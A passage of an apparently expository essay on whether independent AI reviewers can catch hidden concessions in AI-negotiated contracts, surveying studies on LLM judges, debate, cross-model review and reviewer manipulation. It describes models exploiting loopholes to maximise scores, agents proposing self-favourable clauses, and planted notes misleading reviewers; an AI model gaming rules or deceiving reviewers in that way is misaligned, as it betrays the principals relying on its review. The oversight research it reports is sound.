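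This model was therefore slightly more likely to flag an original contract than an altered one. If A thought a draft had a 10% chance of containing a trap, an objection from such a reviewer would lower that to just under 10%. The other three models were little better. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of its best results on internal structural flaws, where it flagged 83% of altered contracts, but by the same calculation it also flagged about 74% of originals.

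Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, because real contracts often contain ambiguities of their own. A reviewer should therefore have to name the passage and explain the harm. AI judges gave the models' explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but about 2 for completeness, and no model cited the right law more than 14% of the time. When the prompt included a worked example, the models missed fewer planted flaws but reported more flaws that were not there.

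These models are now old, and the results on scientific papers suggest newer ones are far more selective. A principal should still ask any provider for the detection rate and the share of sound contracts the system flags.

### Terms that are missing

An omission is harder for a reviewer to notice than a harmful clause because there is no text to flag. For example, the annex in A's deal lets B's committee exclude resources but sets no standard that limits this power. Omissions can be expensive in ordinary contracts too. Roy Choudhury and colleagues mention an American construction case in which the lack of a waiver of consequential damages led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contractor's fee.

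The best evidence on how AI judges handle omissions comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one missing a fact from the consultation. AI judges often overlooked the omission. Rewording the instructions, narrowing the question, taking a vote and searching for a better prompt all failed to make detection good enough to use. More reasoning helped, but the judges were still worse at noticing missing facts than at checking facts that were present. One method that worked was to list every fact in the conversation and check the note for each.

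A can do the same if it lists the protections it wants before anyone reads the draft. The reviewer can then be asked "Does the annex limit what the committee may exclude?" instead of "Is anything missing?" This only helps with protections that A has thought of, and the reviewer may still get the answer wrong. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested whether a small open model, Qwen-3.5 4B, could tell if contracts supported, contradicted or did not mention various statements. When the contract did not mention the matter, the model answered that it did 39% of the time. It made the opposite mistake, overlooking something that the contract did address, only 7% of the time. A version about twice the size was still wrong on roughly a third of the unmentioned matters. Frontier models are probably better, but a reviewer with this tendency could report a limit on the committee that the annex doesn't contain,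 simply because most annexes have one.

A reviewer also has to know what it means when a contract doesn't mention something. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested models on 58 scenarios under each of ten insurance contracts. One scenario was a claim for the accidental death of someone who had been intoxicated. Most of the contracts covered the claim because they had no exclusion for intoxication. The models often answered that the insurer would refuse the claim or that the contract did not apply. For most models, the three most complex contracts were among the five with the most errors.

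Models know a lot about what contracts normally contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause in each of 119 recent contracts, and six models identified the missing clause 87% of the time on average. They did worse with terms that the parties tend to negotiate individually, such as indemnification, where they were right 61% of the time. But the models already knew that a clause was missing and where, which a reviewer would have to discover. A deal to divide star systems also has no standard form to compare it with.

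### Clauses that do harm only in combination

The 35/65 split depends on the main clause, the annex and the clause on leftovers. A draft with 400 clauses contains 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million groups of three. No reviewer can study them all carefully, so it has to guess which clauses to read together. Defined terms help, because a reviewer can follow "developable" from the main clause to the annex. But B can write the leftovers clause without that word, for example by assigning to itself "everything not divided under Article 2".

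Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) point out in *RagHarnessDebugger* that one clause may state a general obligation while another limits it, so a system that reads clause by clause can miss what matters. Their system retrieves passages, checks whether any passage it left out would help, and then revises its answer. On two sets of nondisclosure agreements, it was 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points more accurate than a model that read the full text. These gains are small, but they suggest that a reviewer should do more than load the entire draft and ask for problems.

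Researchers have few tests of traps like the one in A's deal. Roy Choudhury and colleagues studied each type of flaw in isolation and left interacting flaws to future work. *ContraVis* (2026), a tool that displays conflicting passages side by side, relied on artificial contradictions because no public benchmark covers naturally occurring ones across whole contracts. The tool also needs to better distinguish contradictions from legal exceptions.

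Even a perfect detector of contradictions would pass the 35/65 deal, because its provisions favour B without contradicting each other. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) warns that a negotiating agent could propose clauses that are "formally consistent but unexpectedly favourable to itself". It suggests that an AI system translate the parties' intentions into formal clauses, explain those clauses in ordinary language and search for outcomes that obey every clause but nobody intended.

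I think the most promising way to find interactions between clauses is for the reviewer to search for the worst outcome for A that the text allows. The reviewer then doesn't have to guess which clauses work together. Nothing in the 35/65 deal limits how much the committee may exclude, so the reviewer would find that A's share can fall to zero.

The search depends on how accurately the reviewer translates the deal. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) told models that a clause that only excludes some kinds of damages is typically not a cap on liability, since a cap needs a maximum amount or a formula. The models' prior expectations still overrode such definitions. If a reviewer translates "the committee shall consider technical standards" as a binding limit, the search will miss the outcome that hurts A.

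### A trap that may be infeasible to find

Better models would reduce many of these failures, but some traps may be impossible to find with any realistic amount of computing power. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012, first appeared in 2010), Arora, Barak and colleagues made this argument about the mortgage-based securities involved in the 2008 financial crisis.

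In their example, a bank owns assets from many classes, such as home loans to similar borrowers in one region. Assets in some classes, called "lemons", always default, and the rest pay out half the time. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect. The bank groups the assets into many products, each of which pays a fixed sum unless too many of its assets default.

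Suppose a product depends on 400 good assets from different classes. On average 200 of them default, with a standard deviation of 10. If the product fails when more than 220 default, it fails about 2% of the time. If 40 of the assets are lemons instead, all 40 default, along with about 180 of the other 360, so the average rises to 220 and the product fails nearly half the time.

If the bank assigned assets to products at random, the lemons would spread out and the safety margin would absorb most of the damage. A dishonest bank can instead concentrate them in a selected group of products, which Arora and colleagues call the "boobytrap". It can do this in public view. A buyer who looks at one product sees 400 assets from 400 different classes and cannot tell that 40 are worthless.

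The only clue is a pattern across the whole portfolio. The portfolio can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each product and each asset class and a line wherever a product contains an asset from a class. The trap is a dense subgraph, meaning a set of products and a set of classes with more lines between them than chance would produce. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set and rule out a trap. But Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random graph from one with a hidden dense subgraph whose size falls within a certain range.

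This assumption is unproven and stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Better algorithms would reduce the damage a hidden trap could do. But if the assumption holds, adding reviewers does not help, because none of them could find the trap. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove that the bank cheated even after losing their money.

A deal over distant resources could have the same structure. Suppose B sorts millions of star systems into thousands of bundles and privately knows which types of star are barren. If a bundle counts as developable only when enough of its systems turn out to be useful, B could concentrate the barren systems in some of A's bundles. The result requires many bundles, private knowledge and a threshold. It does not apply to the simple 35/65 trap, which anyone can verify once they see the three provisions.

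### Designing the contract so that traps matter less

The seller has no obvious way to prove that a portfolio is clean, because computer scientists believe there is no short proof that a graph lacks a dense part. However, the design of the products greatly affects how much a trap can cost.

Let *N* be the number of asset classes, *M* the number of products and *D* the number of assets in each product. Let *n* be the loss that the lemons would cause if the bank sold the assets directly. Ignoring constant factors, Arora and colleagues find that products with an all-or-nothing threshold lose

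*n* × *N*/(*M*√*D*) when the bank assigns assets at random, and *n* × √(*N*/*M*) with a hidden trap.

If each additional default only reduces the payment a little, the losses are

*n* × *N*/(*MD*) at random, and *n* × √(*N*/(*MD*)) with a trap.

With 4,000 classes, 1,000 products and 400 assets in each, the trap raises the loss on threshold products from 0.2*n* to 2*n*, which is twice what buyers would lose without any products. With gradual payments, the trap raises the loss from 0.01*n* to 0.1*n*. Removing the threshold therefore makes the trap about 20 times less harmful, even if nobody finds it.

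Traps can cost much more in products built from other products. If both layers have thresholds, a trap can cost about half of what all the assets would be worth without lemons, while a buyer who could rule out traps would lose almost nothing.

A can apply these results by avoiding all-or-nothing rules and definitions that depend on other definitions. A can also propose a public lottery. If the lottery sorts the star systems into bundles, B cannot concentrate the barren ones. If B sorts them but the lottery decides who gets each bundle, B is as likely as A to receive a bad one. Arora and colleagues also show that tamperproof products are possible in their simple setting. A guaranteed minimum share of the total value, like the 45% floor considered earlier, would limit A's loss from any of these traps if the parties can measure value afterward.

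### Errors that neither side can locate

Debate between two AI systems has a related problem. The honest side is supposed to win by showing the judge where the other side's argument fails, but sometimes it knows an argument is wrong and can't find the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

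Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but finding them is believed to be infeasible. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater could only say which by finding a factor. Otherwise, the honest debater can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

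Barnes and Christiano also give a general method. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer will have several false claims to build on, and it doesn't need to know which ones they are.

B's delegate could argue that a draft contract is fair because each of its 1,000 clauses is fair. A's reviewer might notice that B is much keener to sign than an equal split would explain, and suspect a trap without knowing where it is. But an overcautious reviewer could raise the same vague suspicion about a sound draft, and the judge would have trouble telling the two cases apart. Honest arguments can be just as long. In one example, less than half of one took about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at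 least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose an answer called prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires the critic to find the error. One system, Alice, divides her claim into parts. The other, Bob, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then must choose a part and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

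Suppose that one of ten parts is false and neither system knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate is off by 0.01. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

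Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can, on average, withstand any dishonest argument without needing much more computing effort than Alice. This holds only if each claim has few parts, because their limit on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. The factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

An honest Alice's argument must also be stable, meaning that if each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρ*ε. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrects the error.

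The claim that a draft contains no hidden concession is about as unstable as a claim can be. Suppose Alice defends it by saying that each of 400 clauses is harmless. If one clause, chosen at random, is harmful, each of her 400 statements has only a 1/400 chance of being wrong, but her conclusion is certainly false. So *ρ* is 400, and the method takes no less work than checking every clause.

The claim that A receives at least 45% of the total is much sturdier. Suppose the deal covers 400 equally valuable regions and A receives 200. A needs 180, so Alice's conclusion fails only if she is wrong about at least 21 of the 200. If she is wrong about a random 21, each has a 10.5% chance of being wrong, and *ρ* is 1/0.105, or about 9.5. A should therefore ask its delegate to defend a claim about the total that leaves some room for error. If the only argument for a sound contract is fragile, the protocol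 rejects the contract. That is safer than approving a bad one, but A could lose a deal worth making.

Experiments have not settled how serious the problem is for current systems. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic often helped a weaker judge, but they tested only problems where a computer can check the answer. In a better test for contracts, one system would defend long agreements with planted flaws, and researchers would measure how often its opponent can identify the harmful clause, not just suspect that there is one.

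### What the principal would regret

A reviewer that understands every clause can still miss a hidden concession if it doesn't know what its principal cares about. For example, a clause that gives B every lifeless planet would matter little to a community that wants places to live, but a great deal to one that values untouched landscapes. The reviewer can't tell from the wording alone how much the clause matters, so it has to predict which losses its principal would regret.

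AI systems are not yet good at predicting expert opinion on questions without a clear answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Four researchers scored each group of AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions, and 68% when counting only revised scores that the researchers felt strongly about. It was 77% on the 92 pairs of proposals kept for the final benchmark, which had clearly different scores.

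The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were only 92 pairs, each figure could be off by about 10 percentage points. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

The set-up in *TASTE* may have been too restrictive. A commenter on its announcement asked about web search and doubted that the available resources were enough for a considered opinion. Research proposals are also very different from contracts, and a principal's wishes may be easier to predict than the views of a group of researchers. But the delegates in Anthropic's book-trading experiment were about as bad at predicting individual people's tastes.

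Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If these belong to the main set of 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such cases models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. A contract reviewer with the same habit would check only whether the draft matches A's written instructions.

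The principal can avoid much of this guesswork by answering the question directly. If a draft involves 50 trade-offs that A might care about, a reviewer that judges 60% of them correctly gets 20 wrong, and even one that does as well as the researchers gets 11 or 12 wrong. A may not have time to study 50 clauses, but it can respond to a few concrete outcomes. For example, the reviewer could report that A will receive 20% of the total if the committee excludes 60% of the resources, and ask whether A would still sign.

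## What makes a second reviewer add something?

Models from different providers often overlook the same flaws, but a principal can also vary what the second reviewer has read, whether it has reviewed the deal before, and how it looks for problems. Supporters of separate review can therefore accept most of the evidence on shared errors and still argue that a well-arranged second review will catch much of what the first one missed.

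### What separates a reviewer from the delegate

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, describes four kinds of independence between a system that produces a piece of work and a system that reviews it:

- **Context:** the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work. In a negotiation this is fresh-context review, so the reviewer of community A's deal never reads B's arguments for leaving "developable" to a committee.
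- **Time:** the reviewer examines the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds.
- **Role:** the reviewer is not subordinate to the system it checks, which might make it defer.
- **Model:** the reviewer is a different model, usually from another provider.

Song treats restricted information as a separate case, in which the reviewer gets the finished work without the original request and has to judge the work on its merits rather than tick off requirements. That could help A if its instructions were flawed. Reviewers told to check for an equal split of "developable" resources would all pass the draft, while one that never saw the instruction might ask what the word covers. But that reviewer wouldn't know that A wants half of the total. A could give its mandate to one reviewer and withhold it from another, as long as both reviewers know who controls the committee.

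In Song's tests, withholding the request raised the F1 scores of two weaker outside reviewers by 2.2 and 3.0 points and lowered the strongest one's by 0.2. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

A review in a fresh session clearly beat only a repeated review. In Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model reviewing its own work had an F1 of 28.6% in a new session, against 21.7% on the second of two reviews in the same session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the new session. The paper's first version had reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but Song withdrew that finding after excluding a run with unverifiable records. So asking the delegate to "look again" is probably a poor use of a second review. A fresh session may help more in a negotiation than in these tests, where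 nobody was arguing in favour of the errors.

### Two reviews of 150 planted errors

For the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, ten each of programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors of different types, such as a false fact, a contradiction or an omission. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models then reviewed the pieces under ten arrangements. Each arrangement covered every piece three times, for a total of 900 sessions. Song excluded 44 of these because the calls had failed or the records were unreliable.

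One fresh-context review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85.

GPT-5.4 therefore added 29 errors to Claude's list, while a second Claude review added only 8.

The pair still did worse than two independent reviewers would have done. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed

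(94/150) × (86/150) = 36%

of the errors, and together they would have found 64%. In fact 65 errors escaped both, compared with an expected 54. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those that Claude had missed. The correlation between their misses works out at about 0.31. That is lower than the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among frontier judges, but high enough to make the independence formula misleading.

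A model from a third provider added almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 29% of the errors in an average review. If its misses had been independent of the other models' misses, it would have caught about 19 of the 65 remaining errors, but it caught two.

### A better reviewer or a different one?

GPT-5.4 on its own found as many errors as the two Claude reviews did together, so the mixed pair may have done better mostly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the models differed. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews helps test this. On the 29 pieces where every session worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The 4.1-point gain was not significant, so Song could not separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one.

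The size of the main result also depends on which reviews we compare. Claude's three fresh-context runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. A program scored the reviews partly by matching keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors. Most of Claude's reviews in the best run were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

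None of the material was a contract. The tutorials are perhaps the closest, and on them every arrangement with an outside model scored higher than every arrangement with Claude, though Claude's fresh-context reviews did best on code. The tutorial result is mildly encouraging for a principal that wants a second provider. The results on omissions are less encouraging, since Claude caught 19% of them in an average review and GPT-5.4 only 21%.

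*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that ability matters, because each of its two models served as both writer and reviewer. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and the other read each solution and submitted a final version without running the code. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the reviewer, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, Claude's fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs and repaired only 3 faulty ones.

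The difference between the two models is the same whichever one reviews, so difference alone can't explain why one arrangement helped and the other did harm. GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs to 84.5% when it reviewed them, so most of the 18-point gain from Claude's review might have come from any competent review. Even the successful pairing did no better than Claude working alone.

Some of the harm came from letting the reviewer rewrite the work. A contract reviewer that only raises objections can't spoil a sound clause itself, though a mistaken objection may still lead the principal to change one.

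### When another family makes the same mistakes

Changing the model family brought no benefit in a fact-checking experiment from November 2026. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models the same 300 claims and prepared evidence. Each model judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

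κ measures shared errors, and 0 again means no more overlap than the models' accuracy predicts. It was 0.78 between a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a Gemma model of similar size from another company, but only 0.52 between the same Qwen model and a smaller Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The larger Qwen model and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

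Pavlíček and colleagues also tested the models as auditors. Models in other roles first quoted evidence for or against a claim. The auditor then decided what each quotation showed, without knowing which side had offered it, and a program used these decisions to reach a verdict or abstain. In cases that the larger Qwen model had judged wrongly on its own, 24 of 52 verdicts were wrong with that same model as the auditor, and 32 of 59 were wrong with Gemma. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that an auditor from another family was more independent.

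The two larger models made errors on the same claims mainly because both tended to judge the evidence insufficient. One claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. Both larger models judged this evidence insufficient, while the smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had.

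The best auditor for the larger Qwen model was therefore the smaller Qwen model. The larger model proposed the evidence and the smaller one audited it. Where this procedure reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the larger model's own, which raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186. But the smaller model also got 186 right by itself, so again the gain may just reflect a better reviewer. Making different errors was not enough either, since the Nemotron model shared relatively few errors with the smaller Qwen model (κ = 0.28) but was right on only 99 claims.

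These results may differ from Song's because the tasks test different skills. Song's reviewers had to notice errors, and models from different providers noticed partly different ones. In the fact-checking experiment, the model was given the evidence, and many errors depended on how much proof it required. A contract reviewer needs both to notice problems and to judge how much proof to require. A second provider's model might be more likely to connect the annex with the leftovers clause, but if both models readily give technical committees the benefit of the doubt, both will still approve the deal.

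In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a broader pattern that fits both results. They had 37 models solve problems and check one another's answers on nine sets of tasks. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

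Checkers from other families produced larger gains on average than the same model or others in its family. The gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. A different provider is a rough sign that two models will differ, though the larger Qwen model and Gemma were an exception. A principal can test for such exceptions by giving each candidate reviewer past drafts with concessions the delegate missed, then choose the one that catches the most.

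### Changing the method instead of the model

Two reviewers can also miss different faults because they use different methods. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. Of the students whose results counted, 27 read the code and 36 tested how the programs behaved. In the second program, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

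From the miss rates for each fault, the researchers calculated the share that would remain after two people had reviewed a program separately:

| Two reviews | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Both read the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Both test the program | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reads, one tests | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reads, one tests, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

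In both programs, combining the methods worked better than using the better one twice. In the second program, the combination even did better than independent reviewers would have. This is the favourable case in Littlewood and Miller's model, where flaws that are hard for one reviewer are easy for the other. It seems more achievable with different review methods than with separately written programs, because a principal can choose methods that target different flaws. However, the evidence is limited to 16 faults and human reviewers.

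Littlewood and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of reviews among methods. If the available methods and their combinations are equally effective for the same effort, the best choice is to spread the reviews as evenly as possible. With five reviews and three methods, that means using two methods twice and the third once, rather than one method three times and the others once each.

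A new method adds something only if it changes what the model does. In the programming-contest tests by Nogueira and colleagues, rewording the prompt made almost no difference to shared failures. Giving the reviewer a different goal may do more. Song had three models examine two software libraries from the perspectives of an attacker, a defender and a designer. Reports by the same model from different perspectives overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 15% for reports by different models from the same perspective. Changing perspective therefore varied the findings nearly as much as changing models did, but nobody checked which findings were real.

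### Four ways to examine the annex

A could give its reviewers four different jobs. Each could expose the trap in the 35/65 deal, but could also fail for a different reason.

| Method | What it could reveal | How it could miss the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the draft with A's mandate | The mandate never gives B the leftovers | It checks only that the draft contains an equal split |
| Translate the terms into formal rules | A's share is (1 − *x*)/2, with no limit on *x* | The translation adds a limit that the annex lacks |
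| Simulate outcomes | B's committee gains by excluding more | The simulated committee is neutral |
| Read the draft from B's side | B can use the committee to enlarge its own share | The reviewer fails to think of the strategy |

**Comparing with the mandate.** *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a system that compares contracts with the templates they came from. It splits a template into key concepts and asks a language model whether the contract contains each one. Using A's mandate as the template would catch missing protections, but a careless reviewer might still accept the 50/50 clause as proof that A gets half of everything.

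The reviewer should therefore also compare in the other direction, listing everything the draft gives B and looking for the part of the mandate that allows each item. It would find nothing that allows the leftovers clause, even if A had carelessly written "developable" into its mandate. But a long contract contains hundreds of terms that no mandate mentions, so the reviewer has to decide which ones matter.

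In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) found a harmful combination of provisions by translating selected company and tax laws into formal rules that a computer can apply. A program then used these rules to explore ways to organise a multinational company. Companies with the same business in the same countries should keep about the same profit after tax, so where the profit jumped, the researchers looked at which rules the company had used. The most profitable structures relied on two Dutch provisions behind the "Dutch sandwich", a well-known part of a scheme that combined several countries' rules.

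A could apply the same test by checking whether its share stays the same whatever the committee decides. The share falls with every exclusion, so the test would expose the trap. The tax scheme was easier to find than an unknown trap would be, because the researchers knew the scheme in advance and could choose the relevant laws.

Formal rules also remove the charitable assumptions readers make. *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (2026) explains that lawyers use background knowledge to interpret a text, whereas formal logic requires the text to state everything a conclusion depends on. By that standard, many conclusions that legally trained annotators had drawn from contracts did not follow from the wording. A lawyer might assume that a technical committee will be impartial, but a formal version would include that assumption only if somebody added it. This strictness would also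 produce false alarms wherever a contract sensibly relies on law or custom to fill a gap.

Translating the legal text into formal logic is the weak point. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models often failed to produce formal versions that were both correct and complete. Even with a correct version, they sometimes ignored its constraints or gave answers that only looked as if they came from formal reasoning. A should have an ordinary logic program draw the conclusions and have a human check the translation of the few clauses that determine the shares.

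**Simulating outcomes.** A model that pursues an advantage can find loopholes it would not recognise on inspection. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated 32 real sets of rules, leaving out the fixes that had since closed their loopholes. They trained a model to get the best results under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies exploited 61% of the weaknesses that the fixes had addressed.

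When the researchers asked the model to criticise the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It was particularly poor at recognising vague procedures and interactions between institutions. This is worrying for A, whose annex gives a committee undefined powers that do harm through another clause. The results suggest that simulation can find flaws that inspection would miss, but they don't show that it is 24 points better, because the two percentages have different bases.

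A principal might not need to train a model to find loopholes. Sampling many strategies from the untrained model covered 54% of the historical loopholes, though some of these are well documented, so the model may have already known about them. The trained model found about 52% of the loopholes that the researchers had planted in rules. In *LegalSim*, Badhe (2025) reports that simulated lawsuits also produced chains of procedural moves that exploited the rules.

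The result depends on the simulated parties' goals. A neutral committee would exclude only useless resources, so the simulation would not reveal the trap. A should therefore simulate a committee that tries to maximise B's share.

**Reading from the counterparty's side** takes the least work of these methods, because the reviewer only has to read the draft as B's adviser and explain how B could profit from it. B's control of the committee is an obvious place for a capable reviewer to start.

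The direct evidence is weaker than the evidence for simulation. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) found that no model consistently devised workable tax strategies from legal texts, although OpenAI's o1-preview produced one that appeared to be entirely new. The models tested are now old. Liu, Mou and colleagues found that models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused to seek the best score under the same rules, so A may get a more useful answer by asking how B could obtain the most from the deal than by asking for ways to exploit it.

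A should keep these reviews separate at first. For example, if the simulation runs on the formal translation, and the translation wrongly limits what the committee can do, both reviews would miss the trap. Once the reviewers have reported, A can use the formal rules to check their objections and calculate how much it stands to lose.

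## Can reviewers be misled or won over?

Using different models with different methods helps only if each reviewer has accurate information about the deal and reports what it finds. The counterparty can give every reviewer the same false information or persuade them to drop their objections. It can also benefit if someone other than the principal controls the reviewers. People also attack AI systems directly, and Mao, Wang and colleagues note in *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in AI commerce, that an agent that judges whether each side has met a deal's terms becomes a target itself.

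### Three signatures on one false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, after Bybit's executives approved the transaction. Bybit (2025) described the transaction that day as a scheduled transfer from a "cold" wallet, which stays offline except when money moves, to a wallet for everyday use. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives each had to sign. Bybit used this rule so that no single person could move the money, according to a New York Times account reprinted as Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

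All the signers relied on the same web page from Safe, a company whose software shows each signer a proposed transaction and collects the signatures. Hackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and changed the code behind the page. MSMT, a group of 11 states that monitors sanctions on North Korea, reports that the signers seemed to be approving a routine internal transfer but were actually handing over control of the wallet. Investigators found the altered code on every machine that started or signed the transaction, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The page also displayed the correct address, according to a Bybit statement quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), so a signer who checked the destination on the screen would have found nothing wrong.

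The signers held their signing keys on hardware wallets, small devices that can display a request separately from the web page. Andrew Fierman of the analytics company Chainalysis says in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM, that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device.

They might not have understood those details anyway. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, compared how the genuine and false requests would have looked on common wallet displays. Both consisted largely of code that people can't read. The most important difference was the operation type, which in the false request let outside code run with the wallet's own powers. Even this was not a sure sign of fraud, because Bybit had used the same operation type for a legitimate transfer in January. Some devices can't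 display such requests in a readable form, so their owners have to sign without being able to read them.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, limited to ordinary transfers, could have shown the signers a readable message. Bybit could also have run an internal service that checked each transaction against fixed policies. For example, a rule that the cold wallet may send money only to Bybit's everyday wallet would have blocked the request, as long as the service read the signed data and not the web page. Bybit already had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but according to Communications of the ACM, examining Safe's web page was probably outside its scope.

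Adding a signer from another company may not help either. In July 2024 the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million from a wallet that required three signatures from WazirX and one from Liminal, an outside company that helped manage the wallet. MSMT says investigators found no evidence of tampering on the three WazirX devices. Security researchers suspect that hackers altered the underlying requests, so that people who thought they were approving a transfer approved a change to the wallet's code.

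### Giving a reviewer its own source

Community A could lose its star systems in much the same way. If a delegate's summary leaves out the annex, every reviewer that relies on the summary is misled, and B can cause this omission deliberately by assuring the delegate that the annex contains only routine definitions. B could also add a note to the draft beside the leftovers clause, such as "standard provision, no effect on the 50/50 split". Fresh-context review doesn't protect against this, because the note is part of the document.

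Let *d* be the chance that the reviewers' common source hides the trap completely. If the source is accurate, suppose that each reviewer independently misses the trap 20% of the time. Three reviewers then all miss it with probability

*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.2³.

With *d* = 5%, this is 5.8%. A fourth reviewer with the same source lowers it only to 5.2%, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 5%. But if one of the original three gets the full text by a separate route, the figure falls to

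0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2³ = 1.8%.

So A gains far more by giving one reviewer its own source than by hiring another reviewer.

That reviewer should receive the complete draft, without comments, directly from the file that A will sign. A program can also calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single character. If the reviewed draft and the final version have the same fingerprint, A knows that it is signing the text its reviewers read, an assurance Bybit's signers didn't have. A has to do the calculation on a machine that B can't reach, or B could fake the match.

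The reviewer also needs a separate way to get facts from outside the draft, such as who appoints the committee. After forming its own view of the text, it can compare that view with the delegate's summary and B's notes. A note saying that the leftovers clause is harmless then becomes a reason to examine the clause more closely.

### Arguments that sway some models

B can still try to talk a well-informed reviewer out of an objection. If an argument that persuades one model persuades them all, extra reviewers offer little protection. Direct tests of contract reviewers are lacking, but simulated markets show how different models react to the same sales tactics.

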